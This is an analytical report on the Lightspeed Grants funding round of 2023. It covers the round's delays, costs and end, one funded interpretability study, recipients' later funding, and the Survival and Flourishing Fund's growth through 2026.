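Lightspeed received about 600 requests. Applicants asked for about $150 million by default and about $350 million at most. One rejected applicant was surprised that the advertised $5 million would cover only about 3% of the default total.

Habryka thought most of the requests fell short of the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, which explains part of the gap between requests and funding. He found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met that standard, and guessed that he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. That is between 10% and 20% of the money requested. He expected Lightspeed to distribute $5 million to $10 million, which meant turning down many projects he thought were worth funding.

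In the end Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million for 95 recipients. This was near the top of his range, and between half and two thirds of the amount he had first picked out. The other evaluators presumably had different favourites, so this may overstate how many of his own choices received money. He was also looking for more funders at the time, so he had reason to stress how many good projects lacked money.

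### Missed dates

Lightspeed had promised answers within 60 days of its launch, or within 14 days for anyone who asked for a venture grant. The round went roughly like this:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | Applications close |
| 20 July | Last day for a 14-day answer about a venture grant |
| 29 July | Lightspeed tells the 200 or more people who asked for both kinds of grant that venture granting is over. It expects to send final decisions on 14 August and money by the end of August |
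| 6 August | The 60 days run out before the final grants are ready |
| About 20 August | New date for the main grants, if the funders took the extra two weeks that Habryka then expected |
| Later | More money arrives, and Lightspeed reverses some of its rejections |

Habryka said the vast majority of rejections went out on time. Applicants with a real chance of a grant had to wait longer, mostly because the funders had not decided how much to give in total or how much to allocate to each evaluator. He had allowed a week for these decisions and now thought three weeks was realistic. His communication with Tallinn was not very direct, and he believed Tallinn had been busy with a series of last-minute opportunities.

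Lightspeed would have been about four days late even without this. Habryka had made administrative mistakes because there were so many applications, and the evaluators had to redo some of their figures and assess a few more projects.

Payments were also delayed. One applicant for a quick grant got an answer within a week but had still not been paid two months later. The applicant could manage, but worried about people who had to plan around the money. Habryka explained that Lightcone had not finished the legal and financial work needed to pay venture grants, and expected to send money within a day or two of finishing it. Meanwhile, he offered advances to venture grant recipients who needed them, and offered to tell applicants in the main round their chances of getting a grant, which for some were above 95%.

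He later remembered this more favourably. Commenting on the forum post *Uncommon career advice*, he wrote that Lightspeed had generally kept to its dates or "only mildly extended them". He thought that everyone who wanted a quick grant had heard back within two weeks, and that the main decisions had come at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later.

His account seems about right for the main round. His claim about quick grants is harder to accept, because the 29 July email went out 23 days after the last applications and reads as though its contents were news to the recipients. He also left out the late payments.

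The commenter who had called the S-Process a strange choice for a fast fund thought Lightspeed's decisions were still pretty quick, though they took much longer than expected. The commenter also thought Lightspeed had handled the wait far better than the LTFF had handled its own slow decisions the year before, but considered it unwise to name a fund after speed, which all its competitors were failing at.

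This verdict rests on the view that uncertainty hurts applicants more than waiting does. According to *Uncommon career advice*, it is worse to expect an answer in 30 days and get it in 35 than to expect it in 90 and get it in 85. By that standard, Lightspeed should have promised answers by the end of August, a deadline it might well have met.

Lightspeed's communication also failed at least once. An applicant who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria heard nothing for several months, then asked whether the answer was no. Lightspeed had emailed on 8 August, but the message bounced.

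The extra money that arrived late helps explain Tranche 2, in which 27 recipients got their first Lightspeed award. Lightspeed had probably rejected some of them at first. Habryka did not say why there was more money, but SFF attributes all of Lightspeed's grants to Tallinn, so the extra money presumably came from him.

### What the round cost

Lightcone paid five evaluators $20,000 each. Habryka estimated that the round also took about eight months of staff time, a substantial part of it his own. He draws no salary but valued his time at about $700,000 a year to the organisation. The round also took up attention across Lightcone, which is harder to value in dollars. He thought running more rounds would be unsustainable without about $500,000 a year.

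If Habryka had done all eight months of work himself, the round would have cost about $567,000 including the evaluators' fees, or 6% of the money recommended for grants. The real figure was probably lower, since other people did some of the work. This seems reasonable for sorting through 600 applications. But Tallinn already had SFF, so a second channel was worth the extra cost only if it led to better grants or brought in other donors.

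### Why Lightcone stopped

Habryka said he would like to revive Lightspeed but had not done so, mainly because Lightcone could not find money to run it and because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, was suing Lightcone.

Lightcone had asked Open Philanthropy to help with Lightspeed's development and running costs, but not to provide grant money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Habryka, after six months of delays Open Philanthropy told Lightcone it would fund only LessWrong, and it never asked how much Lightspeed would cost. His best guess was that nobody there had seriously considered the request.

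He did not think the decision was crazy, since Tallinn was arguably in a better position to pay for this work. He thought years of discouragement had done more harm. Most of it came in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them, and left him with the strong sense that they considered SFF and Lightspeed a waste of time.

The public record supports part of this account, but Habryka is the only source for the discouragement. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for its work outside LessWrong. The other $2.59 million was for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects", so Lightcone may have had slightly more freedom than Habryka suggested.

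Moskovitz replied to Habryka on the Effective Altruism Forum that he also wanted the field to have more donors, and was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have actively dissuaded Habryka from working on this. He accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. When FTX began funding the same causes, he had felt that the field was finally getting more than one big donor, and he returned to the problem only after FTX was gone. He apologised for the effect but did not confirm what his staff had said.

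Habryka wrote that distributing millions of dollars "didn't combine very well with being sued by FTX". He did not explain why, but donors might well hesitate to send money through an organisation that could lose a lawsuit.

None of this explains why Tallinn did not pay the $500,000, which he could have afforded. In 2024 he spent $2.0 million on administration and software alone, on top of his $51 million of endpoint grants, according to Tallinn (2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants shows that $2.23 million of his money went to Lightcone for general support that year, and Lightcone could have spent some of it on Lightspeed.

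Lightcone was short of money overall, though. Habryka said that because of this, he donated more to it than his salary would have been. So Lightcone probably could have paid for a second round, but only by cutting something else. Neither Habryka nor Tallinn seems to have said publicly whether they discussed it.

### What recipients did with the money

The clearest result from a Lightspeed grant is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Adam Shai received $75,500, and *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* credits Lightspeed with funding the first part of the work. Shai then continued it at PIBBSS, which Tallinn was supporting through SFF.

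Shai's team began with a simple random machine. It moves between three hidden states and prints one of three letters at each step. Someone who sees only the letters cannot be sure which state the machine is in, but can keep a running estimate, such as 70% for the first state, 20% for the second and 10% for the third. Each estimate can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this machine the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

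The team trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots, to predict the next letter. They used linear regression to look for the three probabilities among the 64 numbers in the network's final layer, and found the fractal they had predicted. The fractal became sharper during training. As a check, they shuffled which estimate belonged to which sequence of letters, and the pattern disappeared.

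This suggests that the network had learned to track its uncertainty about the hidden state, although nobody had trained it to do so directly. But the example was tiny, and the team did not know how the result would carry over to large language models, which have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

Shai, Teixeira and colleagues presented the work in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. By then, Shai and Paul Riechers had received funding to start a research organisation called Simplex. Its *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025) extends the original finding to a much broader class of random processes. Lightspeed can claim some credit for this work, but it funded only the beginning. A grant that led to a conference paper is also probably not typical of the 95.

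At least a dozen Lightspeed recipients got money again in SFF's 2026 main round. The 2023 amounts below come from the second-half table published by Survival and Flourishing Fund:

| Recipient | Lightspeed, 2023 | SFF, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | $401,627 | $1,842,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | $231,500 | $1,580,000 |
| PauseAI | $20,000 | $1,497,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $226,500 | $1,082,000 |
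| FAR AI | $472,577 | $875,000 |
| Timaeus | $29,400 | $829,000 |
| SecureDNA | $32,930 | $692,000 |
| Simplex (Adam Shai in 2023) | $75,500 | $647,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $16,154 | $492,000 |
| Apollo Research | $277,169 | $315,000 |
| James Payor | $266,000 | $207,000 |
| AISafety Info (two grants in each year) | $196,000 | $188,000 |

Some of the 2026 money appears to depend on recipients raising donations elsewhere. The table shows that these groups survived and still had supporters in the S-Process, but it does not show that their work made anyone safer. Several had other funding in 2023 and would probably have survived without Lightspeed. A recipient's absence in 2026 does not mean that its project failed, since many Lightspeed grants paid one person for a few months' work on a single project.

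### SFF's later rounds

Lightcone never held a second Lightspeed round. Bettors on Manifold, a site where people wager play money on future events, at one point put the chance of one before the end of 2024 at only 30%. SFF, meanwhile, grew quickly:

| Round | SFF's estimate | Expected total | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, main | $5–15 million | $19.86 million | Tallinn |
| 2024, AI chip controls | $1–4 million | $4.1 million | Tallinn, FLI and Blake Borgeson |
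| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.92 million | Tallinn |
| 2026, main | $14–28 million | $63.64 million | Tallinn and Moskovitz |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) moved from two general rounds a year to one, but involved more people in that round. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes twelve evaluators divided among a main track, a freedom track and a fairness track. A project that one group disliked could therefore find a supporter in another, and this second chance was also one of the attractions of having Lightspeed in 2023.

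Other donors were slower to join. Borgeson put about $400,000 into the round for AI chip controls in 2024, and Tallinn was the only Funder in 2025.

That year SFF introduced matching pledges, in which a Funder promises money that a recipient can claim only by raising donations from other people. If Tallinn pledges $500,000 at a rate of one to one, the recipient must raise $500,000 elsewhere to claim it all. At half that rate, it must raise $1 million. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted these terms, since it included the good that the outside money would do.

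*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists "diversifying the funding landscape" as one aim of SFF's matching pledge programme, which is similar to Habryka's aim for Lightspeed. Matching pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025, or 28%. They may have brought in new donors, but may also have moved donations from one charity to another. SFF kept the programme for the next year, according to *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

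In 2026 a second large donor, Moskovitz, joined Tallinn. The grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. About $9.0 million of Tallinn's total appears to be matching pledges. Moskovitz's largest grant in the round was $3,011,000 for Lightcone.

Habryka had wanted Lightspeed to attract funders other than Tallinn. SFF now had one in Moskovitz, who was giving almost as much as Tallinn, but there is no sign that Lightspeed played any part in this. Moskovitz had already funded much of the field through Open Philanthropy, so his arrival reduced SFF's reliance on Tallinn more than it reduced the field's reliance on a few rich people.

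By then Habryka had become quite critical of SFF. In the 2026 conversation with Chen, he said he was proud of the work they had done together but found SFF risk-averse and too opinionated about what people could fund. He objected to a rule that, as he described it, permanently bars anyone who appears to advocate violence, even in a fictional character's joke.

A decision to block Speculation Grants for advocacy groups finally pushed Habryka to build an alternative. He said about 25 organisations had expected to receive money this way, and guessed that the decision had delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding. He also said that applicants needed a Speculation Grant to qualify for the main round, so losing one could exclude them from that round as well as delay their money. At least one campaign group, PauseAI, still received a recommendation for about $1.5 million in the main round.

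Chen defended some of what SFF does, noting that its grants come without restrictions on spending and that its Speculation Grants arrive fairly quickly. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, has published an update that covers SFC's approach to "risk and autonomy", though it may not have been a reply to Habryka.

Habryka's alternative became Lightcone Commons. He hoped to start with a round of about $10 million in August 2026, roughly what Lightspeed had recommended three years earlier. It is unclear whether that round took place.
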